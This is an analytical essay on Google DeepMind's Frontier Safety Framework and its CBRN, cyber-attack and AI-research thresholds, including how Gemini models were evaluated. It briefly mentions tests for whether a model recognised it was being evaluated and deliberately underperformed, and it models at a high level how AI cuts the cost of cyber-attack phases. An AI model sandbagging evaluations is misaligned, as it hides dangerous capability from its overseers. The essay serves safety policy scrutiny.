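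For a model that reaches a TCL, Google DeepMind promises safeguards in proportion to the smaller risk. It says it may add more TCLs as its threat modelling develops. Cyber attack doesn't have one yet, so no threshold would cover a model that made moderately damaging cyber attacks much easier.

The change also loosened the written rule for choosing domains. Google now describes risk identification as looking for areas where "significant or severe" risks may arise, so it could perhaps add an area with no path to severe harm. However, the opening statement of scope still mentions only severe risks. Google hasn't yet had to choose between the two statements, because every current domain has at least one CCL.

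### Trying the rule on a new risk

To test the rule, suppose an employee proposed disruption of financial markets as a new domain.

The employee's colleagues would first need to separate two risks in the proposal. One is misuse, where a criminal group might use a model to drive down prices on purpose and profit from the fall. The other is a structural risk, where thousands of investors might rely on trading agents built on the same model, and the agents might all sell at once although nobody wanted a crash. The company would probably leave out the structural risk, even if it could do more damage. The colleagues would need more information to decide on the misuse case.

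- How large could the loss be? Google gives no figure for "severe" or "significant" harm, even in the glossary it added in version 3.1. Nor does it explain how to count a crash that wipes a trillion dollars off share prices and reverses by the evening, or how to compare lost money with lost lives.
- Which step on the path is the hard one? A manipulator needs a strategy, accounts, a way to avoid the market's surveillance, and a great deal of money to trade with. If money is the main obstacle, a more capable model won't help much.
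- How much would the model add? The baseline is a world without generative AI, but that world still has the trading software that firms have used for decades. The company hasn't set a minimum amount of uplift.
- How does the risk compare with those already on the list? "Most likely" implies a ranking, and Google hasn't said how far down the ranking it is willing to go. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes its misuse domains simply as areas where misuse "may result in severe harm". Many more areas would pass that test.
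- How good are the defences? Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades. When it recommends security levels, Google treats good defences as a reason for lighter protection, but it doesn't say whether they can keep an area off the list altogether.
- Is the risk already covered? Breaking into an exchange's computers is a cyber attack, and using a model to talk investors into a panic might count as harmful manipulation.

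The last question has a precedent. When Google DeepMind removed autonomy as a domain in version 2.0, it argued that its section on misalignment now covered most of the serious risk, and that the remaining misuse didn't need heightened deployment safeguards. It could decline to add financial markets as a domain for the same reasons, even if it agreed that a crash would be severe. This suggests that the company also considers whether a separate domain would lead it to do anything it isn't already doing, although that criterion isn't part of the stated rule.

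Now suppose the colleagues agreed that a model would raise the yearly chance of a $300 billion loss by one percentage point, adding $3 billion of expected harm a year. One could still vote to add the domain and another to reject it without either breaking the rule. The rule covers what to look into, but the decision depends on cut-offs that the company hasn't published and may not have.

### The case for publishing more

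*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, argues that the company "could better justify" its thresholds. It also says that the Framework depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, since Google says it may consult external experts "as needed" but doesn't specify when, how, or with what information. None of the four versions of the Framework lists the areas the company considered and rejected, gives a probability for any domain, or includes a complete threat model.

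Google DeepMind has published some of this material in pieces. Version 1.0 of the Framework named the areas Google DeepMind might add next, and a footnote in version 2.0 explained why it had dropped autonomy. The Gemini 3 Pro report summarises the threat modelling for each domain and cites research papers with more detail. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on threat models for each area of risk. Most of these sections are about a page long, so they give more detail than the Framework but are probably still summaries.

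Google DeepMind's main reply, as it put it in 2024, is the "nascency of the underlying science". Since version 3.0 of the framework, it has also warned that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The Gemini 3 Pro report calls the company's estimates of CBRN harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate. A precise probability would look more reliable than it was, and other developers or governments might rely on it too heavily.

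The reply is most convincing for machine learning research, where the company says it made no numerical estimates of harm and so has none to publish. It is less convincing for CBRN, where the company did attempt estimates and says they can help it prioritize scenarios. If they are good enough for that, the company could publish them as wide ranges with their main assumptions. Readers could then see whether a domain depended on one doubtful assumption or on several independent ones.

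Secrecy has a better justification in some cases, because a detailed account of how to carry out a biological attack might help someone do it. Google doesn't give this as its reason for leaving threat models out of the Framework, though it does say, in the part on sharing information with governments, that it has to consider "proprietary and sensitive information". The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold the steps of a particular attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold the names of the areas Google rejected or a few sentences on why it rejected each one.

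## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

In 2024 Google DeepMind set two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for biosecurity, one for models that help amateurs and one for models that help experts, and gave a separate argument for each. Nine months later it widened the domain to all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and dropped the expert CCL.

### Amateurs and experts

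A model would reach the amateur CCL if it significantly helped a non-expert develop known biological threats, and so made that person more able to cause severe harm than other means would. The argument for this threshold is that amateurs lack knowledge, which a model could supply to many people at once by suggesting a plausible plan or giving detailed instructions.

The expert CCL concerned people with at least a PhD, and new threats rather than known ones. Google DeepMind reasoned that only "a very small number" of biological agents could do harm of exceptional magnitude. If a model helped an expert enhance one of these agents or find an equally harmful one, a very severe attack "or accident" would become more likely. The argument therefore covers more than misuse, since a well-meaning researcher could create a dangerous agent that then escaped from the laboratory.

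A rough formula, which isn't Google DeepMind's own, shows how the arguments differ:

expected harm per year = N × p × s × H

The expected harm from a group in a given year depends on the number of people in it, the chance that any one of them attempts an attack, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attack would do. There are a great many amateurs, but their attempts have almost no chance of succeeding. A model that supplied the knowledge they lack would raise that chance. The few experts are already more likely to succeed, so the main worry with them is that a model would make a successful attack more harmful.

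The argument that AI could help amateurs build weapons depends on lack of knowledge being their main obstacle. If amateurs mostly fail because they lack equipment, patience or laboratory practice, good instructions will raise their chance of success much less. The first Framework cites no experiment on this point.

### Why biology came first

In May 2024 Google DeepMind did not explain why it deferred chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, although it already had tests for all three. Without a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for these risks, a worrying result on one of the tests couldn't trigger a response plan under the Framework.

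There is a good case for putting biology first, although OpenAI's framework at the time treated all four as one category. Some biological agents spread from person to person, so a small release could harm people far away. The damage from a chemical attack depends much more on how much of the chemical the attacker has. A nuclear attack requires rare, closely guarded material that a chatbot can't supply. A language model therefore seems likely to make the most difference in biology, where the possible harm is also very large. Developers should still test for the other three, but with lower priority.

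When Google DeepMind widened the domain in February 2025, it gave only one reason alongside the new definition, the same one it gave for every misuse domain, which was that early research suggested severe harm might be most likely there. It didn't mention any new finding about chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. The tests already existed, so the company may simply have been adding what the first version had left out.

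Biology still seems to have been the main concern. The new threshold referred to a "mass casualty event", and the company's only example of one was the use of a "self-replicating CBRN agent", which in practice means a biological agent, since chemicals and radioactive materials don't replicate.

### From mass casualties to expected harm

The table shows how the CBRN thresholds have changed.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Kind of help | Resulting harm |
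|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur CCL, 1.0 | Non-experts | Developing known biological threats | Greater ability to cause severe harm |
| Expert CCL, 1.0 | People with a PhD or more | Developing new biological threats | Possible incident of high severity |
| CBRN CCL, 2.0 | People with low resources | Significant help with "dual-use scientific protocols" | Substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event |
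| CBRN CCL, 3.0 and 3.1 | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| CBRN Tracked Capability Level (TCL), 3.1 | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |

Dual-use protocols are scientific procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. Reference scenarios are Google DeepMind's accounts of how an attack might happen, and the Framework doesn't list them.

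Version 3.0, released in September 2025, made the CBRN threshold broader in some ways and narrower in others, as part of Google DeepMind's general move to basing thresholds on expected harm. The threshold now also covers help given to people with medium resources. That help is no longer limited to scientific protocols, so help with planning an attack could count. Severe harm need not mean mass casualties, so an attack that killed few people but made a city centre unusable for years might also qualify.

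To qualify, a model must now increase expected harm. A model that makes people better able to carry out an attack might not qualify if hardly anyone would try. The model's help must also make a difference in one of the reference scenarios.

In Version 3.0, Google DeepMind also gave a new reason for concern about this domain, writing that "the difficulty of building defenses against certain CBRN threats" would make a leak of the model's weights highly damaging. But it treats society's ability to defend itself against cyber attack and harmful manipulation as a reason for lighter security in those domains.

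In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security level for the CBRN CCL from 2 to 2+. It still thinks that those likely to gain the most from a model that reaches this CCL probably could not steal it. The higher level makes more sense if the worry is that a more capable group, or an employee, would steal the weights and leak or sell them.

The new CBRN TCL covers smaller attacks than the CCL and is worded differently. A model reaches it by creating a "material risk" of such attacks, and the definition doesn't mention expected harm. Google could therefore decide that a model had reached the TCL without estimating how much harm the model would add in total. This lower threshold may matter most for chemical and radiological threats, because many possible attacks of these kinds would be serious without causing mass casualties. Google hasn't said whether this is why it started with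 CBRN when it introduced TCLs for misuse.

### The missing expert threshold

In 2024 Google DeepMind expected to add higher CCLs to its existing domains as its research went on, but in the next version of the framework it removed the expert CCL, the higher of its two for biosecurity. The company explained in that version why it had dropped autonomy, but not the expert CCL. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention the removal.

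Google DeepMind also changed how it classifies attackers, which narrows the gap. Version 1.0 grouped them by expertise, while later versions group them by resources. A biologist with a doctorate and little money is both an expert and a low-resourced actor, so the current CCL could cover a model that helped that person. It doesn't cover help to a state weapons programme. It also may not cover an accident in a legitimate laboratory, because the Framework defines misuse as harm caused by "threat actors".

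One possible explanation is that developers were settling on a common standard. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, reports an emerging consensus, with "convergence around a 'non-expert uplift' threshold", although some developers have additional thresholds. It came out three months after version 2.0, so it can't have prompted the change, but Google DeepMind may have been moving in the same direction as its competitors.

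Testing may have been another difficulty. To find out whether a model can help an expert create a new threat, testers would have to judge whether the invention would work, and they couldn't responsibly build it to check.

In the later versions, Google DeepMind gives a partial argument for concentrating on less capable people by describing those with low to medium resources as "likely to experience the most CBRN uplift". But this doesn't address the 2024 argument for an expert threshold, which was about the size of the harm. In the formula above, a small increase in an expert's chance of success could matter more than a large increase in an amateur's if the expert's attack would be a thousand times worse.

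### How the company models the threat

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says its CBRN threat modelling begins by looking for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give an attacker meaningful help. Staff then make rough estimates of the harm, both to rank the scenarios and to get some idea of how much more harm a particular kind of attacker would cause with the model's help.

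Very rough estimates of deaths can be good enough to rank attacks. Suppose one attack might kill 100,000 people and another might kill 100, and either estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The first would still kill at least 10,000 people and the second at most 1,000, so the ranking would hold. If the estimates were 1,000 and 500, the ranking could easily be wrong. It also becomes less reliable once staff account for how likely each attack is, which may be even harder to estimate than the number of deaths.

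Deciding whether a model has reached the CCL is harder than ranking scenarios, because the company has to judge whether the added harm is large enough. If every estimate were ten times too low, the ranking would not change, but a dangerous model could appear to be below the threshold.

### What the tests of Gemini 3 Pro found

The company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro included multiple-choice questions to measure its knowledge of biology and chemistry. Testers shuffled the answer options and asked each question several times, because a model may favour options in certain positions or vary its answers to the same question.

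Google DeepMind relies on these scores mainly when they are low, because a low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A high score doesn't show that the model could help someone carry out an attack, which takes more than knowledge. This is why the company didn't conclude from Gemini 3 Pro's better score on DNA cloning that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

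Staff also asked open-ended questions, varying the attacker's background, resources, equipment and intended harm. The answers were generally accurate, but they contained little that wasn't already on the web and left out details that people with low to medium resources would need.

Experts then tried to get dangerous help from the model in a set of detailed scenarios. Each scenario had several stages, with a short summary of what someone could learn at each stage from the internet alone. The experts looked for anything the model added to this baseline and found minimal uplift in all four areas.

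Gemini 3 Pro's answers to nuclear questions were generally accurate and actionable, but they carried little weight under the Framework because the same information was already available online. Under a rule against giving out any dangerous information, they might have counted as a serious problem.

In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mainly saved time by bringing public information together. Google DeepMind judged that this wasn't enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. It doesn't say how much time the model saved, which matters because in the cyber domain the company treats reducing the resources an attack needs as the central form of uplift, and time is one of those resources. The difference may be justified if would-be attackers fail in laboratory work rather than in research, since faster reading wouldn't help them in the lab.

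Outside specialists also tested the model. For chemical and biological risks, they found that it might save technically trained people time but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, but its answers were too incomplete to give significant uplift. The company considered these findings consistent with its own results.

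The finding about training fits poorly with the Framework's current approach. Under the 2024 argument about amateurs, people who know the least should gain the most. These testers found the model more useful to trained people, who are closer to the experts covered by the abandoned threshold. Saving a trained person time is much less than helping them discover a new threat, so the finding doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old expert CCL. But it suggests that Google DeepMind should explain why it no longer needs an expert CCL.

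### The laboratory trial

Written tests can't show whether a beginner could follow the instructions with real equipment. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. Google DeepMind calls it an "open question" how far test scores reflect real-world risk, so it also considered preliminary results from an experiment in a physical laboratory.

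Panoplia Laboratories, an outside organisation, ran the experiment as a randomized controlled trial, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded. Novices worked on tasks related to a biological threat scenario. Some had access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so if the group with language models does clearly better, the models are probably the reason.

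Laboratory trials that measure how much access to a language model helps novices are the most direct test of the argument for the amateur threshold. If access makes little difference, then either missing knowledge probably isn't the novices' main obstacle or the internet already supplies most of it. If access makes a large difference, the 2024 argument was right, and written tests may understate the danger.

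Google DeepMind gave no success rates or group sizes for the trial in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It called the preliminary results "a useful signal" and considered them alongside other evidence. Taken together, the evidence did not show that Gemini 3 Pro gives dangerous uplift to people with low to medium resources.

The size of such a trial affects how reassuring its results can be. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone and a language model would double this to 20%. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and a much smaller trial could easily miss it.

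The trial also used an older model than the one the company was assessing. It compared language models in general with the internet, so it may not show what Gemini alone contributes. And because the participants were novices, it can't show how much a model would help an expert.

### Did recalibration make the threshold more accurate?

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, about seven weeks before version 3.0 of the framework came out, so the mass-casualty definition still applied when Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google applies safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, as was the case with Deep Think at first.

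The Gemini 3 Pro report has one sentence on the later analysis that cleared Deep Think and doesn't specify which definition the analysts used. If they used the February 2025 definition, the company's first worry was unfounded under the standard at the time, and it had a good reason to recalibrate its tests. If they used the September definition, Deep Think may have reached the old CCL but not the new one, in which case the company cleared it by changing the definition.

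Gemini 3 Pro's failure to reach the new alert threshold also doesn't show whether that threshold is more accurate or simply higher. Either change would reduce false alarms, but a threshold that was simply higher would miss more of the dangerous models. If Gemini 3 Pro is harmless in this respect, it would stay below the threshold in both cases.

A better comparison would assess both models under both sets of rules. The Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't show whether Deep Think would have reached the new CBRN alert threshold or whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old one, and it doesn't give either threshold.

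Some of the evidence favours the company. Its red-teamers and outside testers found little uplift for the people the CCL covers, so it was reasonable not to raise an alarm over Gemini 3 Pro. The company also kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution, which it would have had less reason to do if it had moved the threshold only to avoid them. These points support its judgement of Gemini 3 Pro, but they don't show that the new threshold will give enough warning of a more dangerous model, and the company has published very little evidence that it will.

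Version 3.1 also allows Google to change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the CCL. This is sensible in principle, since an alert that goes off far too early isn't much use. Google can also test more often or adjust the threshold if rapid progress makes the margin look too small. But Google decides how distant the model is, and the Framework doesn't require it to publish the old and new thresholds when it changes one.

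In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company's models had not yet reached a critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She said the company wouldn't launch a model without appropriate safeguards if it was reaching such a level.

King spoke three months before Google DeepMind published its report on Gemini 4 Argon, which has separate assessments for the CBRN CCL and the new TCL. The CCL assessment takes up about five pages and the TCL assessment about one. The CBRN part also covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it deliberately underperformed, which matters because a model that hid its knowledge of biology would look safer than it was. A later part, on attempts to get round the model's safeguards, has a heading for chemical and biological harm but none for radiological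 or nuclear harm, so the company still seems to give some CBRN threats more attention than others.

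## Cyber attack

Google DeepMind began with two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for cyber attack and now has one. In 2024, one CCL covered models that could attack poorly defended targets unaided, and the other covered models that could help an amateur attack well-defended ones. The remaining CCL covers only high-impact attacks, and the company bases its modelling of them largely on the cost of an attack.

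### The two arguments of 2024

Under the first Framework, a model would reach the automation threshold if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. Opportunistic attackers pick easy victims instead of pursuing a particular one. Amateurs could already do this, so Google DeepMind was concerned with the cost and number of such attacks. Someone who works on each victim by hand can attack only a limited number in a week. Once software does all the work, another attempt costs almost nothing, so attacks that rarely succeed or earn very little become worth trying.

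The other threshold was for a model that enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. Such attacks take skill and effort at every step. Google DeepMind thought that models that were better at programming, using tools and understanding strategy could get amateurs past the steps where they would otherwise fail. Here, even a few extra attacks might cause severe harm.

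The total damage could be similar either way. If automation led to 100,000 attacks that each cost the victim $30,000, the loss would be $3 billion, and a single attack on a power grid might cause as much. But the two arguments require different tests. Testers can find out whether a model can automate an attack by having it attack a practice network without human help. To measure how much the model helps amateurs, they have to compare amateurs with and without it, as in the laboratory trial on biological threats.

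### From two thresholds to one

| Threshold | What the model does | Attacks covered | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber autonomy, 1.0 | Carries out the attack by itself | Opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security | Full automation |
| Cyber enablement, 1.0 | Enables an amateur | Sophisticated and severe attacks | Not specified |
| Cyber autonomy, 2.0 | Makes a complete attack cheaper | Attacks on organisations with weak security | A "drastic" reduction in cost, for example through full automation |
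| Cyber uplift, 2.0 | Assists an attacker | High-impact attacks | At least a tenfold reduction in cost or resources |
| Cyber uplift, 3.0 and 3.1 | Assists an attacker | High-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

Version 2.0 of the framework replaced the amateur attacker of the 2024 version with "fairly well-resourced threat actors". These groups could already attempt a severe attack, but Google DeepMind was concerned that a model would let them do it for less money and therefore more often. Amateurs raise a different concern. If they gain the ability to attack a power grid, they may have motives that established groups don't, and they may be harder to deter.

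The tenfold figure at least gave outsiders a specific threshold to debate. Google DeepMind measured the reduction against an attacker using the AI tools of 2024, so help those tools already gave didn't count. Version 3.0 changed the baseline to a world without generative AI. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without generative AI and $800,000 with the tools of 2024. Under version 2.0, a model would have had to cut the cost to $80,000 to reach the threshold. Against the new baseline, a tenfold reduction would mean cutting it to $100,000.

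The new baseline alone would have made the threshold slightly easier to reach, which is the more cautious choice. But in the same revision, Google DeepMind dropped the tenfold figure and adopted expected harm as its general standard for misuse, so an outsider can't tell whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach overall.

Version 3.0 also has no automation threshold, and Google DeepMind gave no reason there for removing it. Perhaps the company thought that an attack on a small business or a school was not severe enough for a framework about severe harm, but the 2024 argument was about the number of attacks, not the severity of each one. Under the current wording, the uplift has to be "with high impact cyber attacks", so a model that automated a vast number of minor attacks might stay below the CCL however much total damage they did. It wouldn't reach a lower threshold either,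 because cyber attack has no Tracked Capability Level.

Outsiders could also check the old threshold more easily than expected harm, because they could test on a practice network whether a model can complete a simple attack unaided.

The timing of the removal is also awkward, because the automation threshold was about the speed and scale of attacks. Six months earlier, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), whose eight authors all worked at Google DeepMind, had concluded that AI was mainly increasing speed and scale and had not given attackers breakthrough abilities.

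### What an attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI here is that it could sharply reduce the time, money and skill needed for a sophisticated attack. Some stages of these attacks have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills, so only well-resourced groups could carry out the attacks. AI that can do those stages easily would remove that barrier.

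The paper compares its method to the way economists measure inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods. The researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves. To choose the attacks, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with other records of past incidents. They favoured types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI.

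For its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind applied similar reasoning to severe attacks. It started with more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including data theft, ransomware and state espionage. Staff divided each attack into seven phases, from researching the target, through preparing and delivering the tools, to achieving the attacker's goal. They went through each case with one or two experts, who estimated the cost of each phase. The company then estimated what proportion of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

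Rodriguez and colleagues describe a closely related survey in more detail. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 attacks from 2010 or later. To make the figures comparable, they assumed that a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI tools. They gave ranges for the working days and direct expenses in each phase, and rated their own confidence. Seven attacks had two assessors and six had one, and a second expert always reviewed the reasoning. The researchers converted the labour to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each phase's share of the total.

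On average, preparing the tools accounted for 36% of the cost, researching the target for 19% and the final phase for 18%. The other four phases together accounted for a little over a quarter. These averages can shift a lot with a single case, because the cases were few and some were extreme. The final phase cost an average of $525,000 across the cases in which it was a major expense, but leaving out the SolarWinds espionage attack of 2020 reduced this to $16,500.

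### How much automation a tenfold saving needs

Once the company has a cost and an automated share for each phase, the cost that remains is a simple sum:

remaining cost = Σ cᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)

where cᵢ is the cost of phase i and aᵢ is the share of that phase AI can automate. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes these ingredients without printing a formula or the estimates themselves, so the numbers in this example are invented.

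| Phase | Cost without AI | Share automated | Cost remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Total | 100 | | 49.5 |

Although AI does at least half the work in six of the seven phases, the attack still costs about half as much as before, far from a tenfold reduction. Most of the remaining cost is in phases 4 and 7. Even if AI did all of phase 4 at no cost, the total cost would still be 29.5, a reduction of about 3.4 times.

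A tenfold saving requires AI to remove 90% of an attack's total cost, so a single phase can rule it out if that phase makes up more than 10% of the cost and AI can't help with it. Rodriguez and colleagues define a "bottleneck" as any phase that takes at least 10% of the resources, which is almost the same cutoff, perhaps by coincidence. In their survey, the three most expensive phases together averaged nearly three quarters of the cost. An AI system that did all three for free would reduce the total by a factor of about 3.6. A model can therefore become very good at several parts of an attack and still fall well short of the 2025 threshold.

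The sum leaves out the cost of the AI's work, although someone has to pay for the computing and check the results. It also leaves out changes in how attackers work. They would presumably move towards whatever AI had made cheap, as Rodriguez and colleagues expect, and this would make the true saving larger than the calculated one.

The estimates also reflect a skilled professional's costs. An amateur may be unable to complete phase 4 however much they spend, so a model that made it possible would matter more to them than any percentage saving. The cost model therefore suits the company's 2025 concern with capable groups better than its 2024 concern with amateurs.

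The current threshold refers to expected harm, which a cost saving doesn't directly measure. If the cost of an attack halves, a group with a fixed budget can pay for about twice as many. But the group may already have had enough money and held back because it feared arrest or retaliation, in which case a cheaper attack changes little. Google DeepMind hasn't published its reasoning for getting from cost savings to expected harm.

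### Results from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's main cyber test began as a set of 50 unpublished hacking challenges from an outside firm, Pattern Labs. Each challenge tests a skill that an attacker would need in one of the costly phases of an attack, so success suggests that AI could reduce that cost. Twelve of the challenges are rated "hard", meaning difficult even for experienced practitioners.

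Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the set. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the hard ones. It did best on challenges about remaining undetected, with a 40% success rate. The researchers associated those skills mainly with two late phases of an attack, which averaged only 3% and 6% of the cost in their survey, so the model's help there would have saved an attacker relatively little.

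Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to reach the alert threshold for the cyber CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It used an unintended shortcut on two of these, but the company's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them without it. Outside testers were less impressed with Gemini 3 Pro, finding that it was faster than people at certain well-defined tasks but still had more trouble with hard tasks than with easy ones.

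For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, so the score of 11 out of 12 challenges solved doesn't measure how reliable the model is. The rule is still sensible for a warning system, because a real attacker can often try again too.

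The company had expected these challenges to become too easy for models, so it worked with the same firm on 13 harder ones. Each simulates a complete multi-stage attack, and together they extend the company's tests to all seven types of attack in Rodriguez and colleagues' basket. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was above the alert threshold but below the CCL. With the new set, the company also still measures automation, although it no longer has a threshold for it.

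One score is near the top of its scale and the other is zero, so together they show only that the model's ability is somewhere in between. The model could have made partial progress on the new challenges, of the kind that Google DeepMind's researchers measured with milestones in 2024, but the Gemini 3 Pro report gives no partial scores for them. The report describes estimating cost reduction as the overall aim, but it doesn't convert the results into an estimate, and experts instead made the decision after reviewing the results.

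ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' published terms, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. That makes at least four models in a row with this result, including Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This could mean that Google DeepMind set the alert threshold cautiously low, or that the CCL is further away than the company thought when it set the threshold.

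In July 2026 the company still said that none of its models had reached a critical level. Gemini 4 Argon followed at the end of September. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google offered it first to selected security specialists through its Fairwind Program. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these specialists would get it without the usual cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait.

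This order of release doesn't show whether Argon reached the cyber CCL, because version 3.1 allows low-risk releases to a small group even when a model has reached a CCL. The October report on Argon covers the CCL assessment separately from the trusted-access programme. It also has separate sections on how well the cyber safeguards cover dangerous requests and how well they resist attempts to bypass them.

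### Whether defence will keep up

Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model at the cyber CCL "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but in version 3.0 it recommended only security level 2 for the weights. It argued that if the weights were stolen, defenders could use AI to protect their systems and society would adapt. It concluded that stricter security was probably not worth the harm to innovation. In version 2.0 it had argued much the same, calling the net harm of a theft "ambiguous".

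In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised the level to 2+ but left the argument unchanged. The company still names states as likely thieves, but the measures added at level 2+ are meant to stop insiders and non-state groups. This would be reasonable if defence did cancel out most of the damage.

The argument looks less decisive when compared with CBRN, where the company recommends the same security level for nearly opposite reasons. For CBRN it expects weak defences but thieves who are not very capable, whereas for cyber attack it expects capable thieves and good defences.

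Evidence from 2026 shows that AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks has grown quickly. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that AI performance on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

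The institute also runs two simulations of complete attacks. One has 32 steps, and the other imitates an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete both, succeeding in three of ten attempts at the industrial control simulation. These results show that the score of zero out of 13 on Google DeepMind's challenges in November 2025 was a poor guide to how long models in general would keep failing at complete attacks. They don't show how Gemini would do on those challenges, which are different tests.

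Defenders have gained as well. Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). At the end of October, Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, for finding flaws, proving they are exploitable, and repairing them. It too is limited to trusted defenders, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (The Culled Criterion, 2026), from an AI-assisted newsroom.

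Evidence that attackers and defenders gain equally is harder to find. The research group Epoch AI examined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits, which are ways of turning a known weakness into a working attack. Defenders use exploit development to find out which flaws are urgent, but attackers can't do without it. In April, Williams (2026) reported in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* that none of 11 models passed a test of detecting attacks in realistic activity records. This is weak evidence, since the security company Simbian designed the test and set the pass mark. None of these results comes from the experiment that would matter most, which would give attackers and defenders the same model and give defenders a realistic amount of time to prepare.

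Google DeepMind's argument is weakest on timing. A thief can use a stolen model the same day, but a fix protects nobody until people install it. A bank may do that within hours, while a small clinic may take months or never do it. The organisations that adapt most slowly are likely to be those with weak security, which the automation threshold that the company dropped was meant to protect.

Google's release plans are also in tension with the argument. Giving Argon to defenders first lets them find and repair flaws before others have the model. That head start helps only while attackers can't get a copy. If a state stole the weights in the first week, it would have the same model as the defenders, without the guardrails, while most of the flaws were still unrepaired. The more Google relies on early access to keep defence ahead, the stronger the case for protecting the weights against states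 as well.

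## Machine learning research

All four versions of Google DeepMind's Framework include a domain for models that speed up or automate AI research, although writing better code for training AI does not itself hurt anyone. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for these models than for models that help with biological or cyber attacks.

The framework covers machine learning research partly because a model that is good at it could help people build other dangerous models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* describes the danger as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Suppose a criminal group wants a model that can plan attacks on power grids, but every developer that has one guards it. If the group had enough computing power and a model that was good at AI research, it might build the model it wanted. A model could therefore be below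 every Critical Capability Level (CCL) in the other domains and still lead to the harms those levels describe.

In 2024 the company qualified this argument by saying that the spread of cutting-edge AI to malicious people would make harm more likely if the AI models of that time had "capabilities like the ones described in other CCLs". If the best models couldn't help with an attack, it would matter less who had them. The company set no such condition for models that fully automate research, because their owners could soon develop capabilities beyond the other CCLs.

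The framework also covers machine learning research because of the pace of AI development. According to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the uncontrolled spread of these abilities could make it much harder for society to manage and adapt to that pace. The American and British AI safety institutes have raised similar concerns. Their joint report, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), names risks from a "rapid pace of change in AI development" and from AI agents that help to build harmful systems.

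### The thresholds for acceleration and automation

Each version has one threshold for speeding up AI research and another for automating it.

| Version | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
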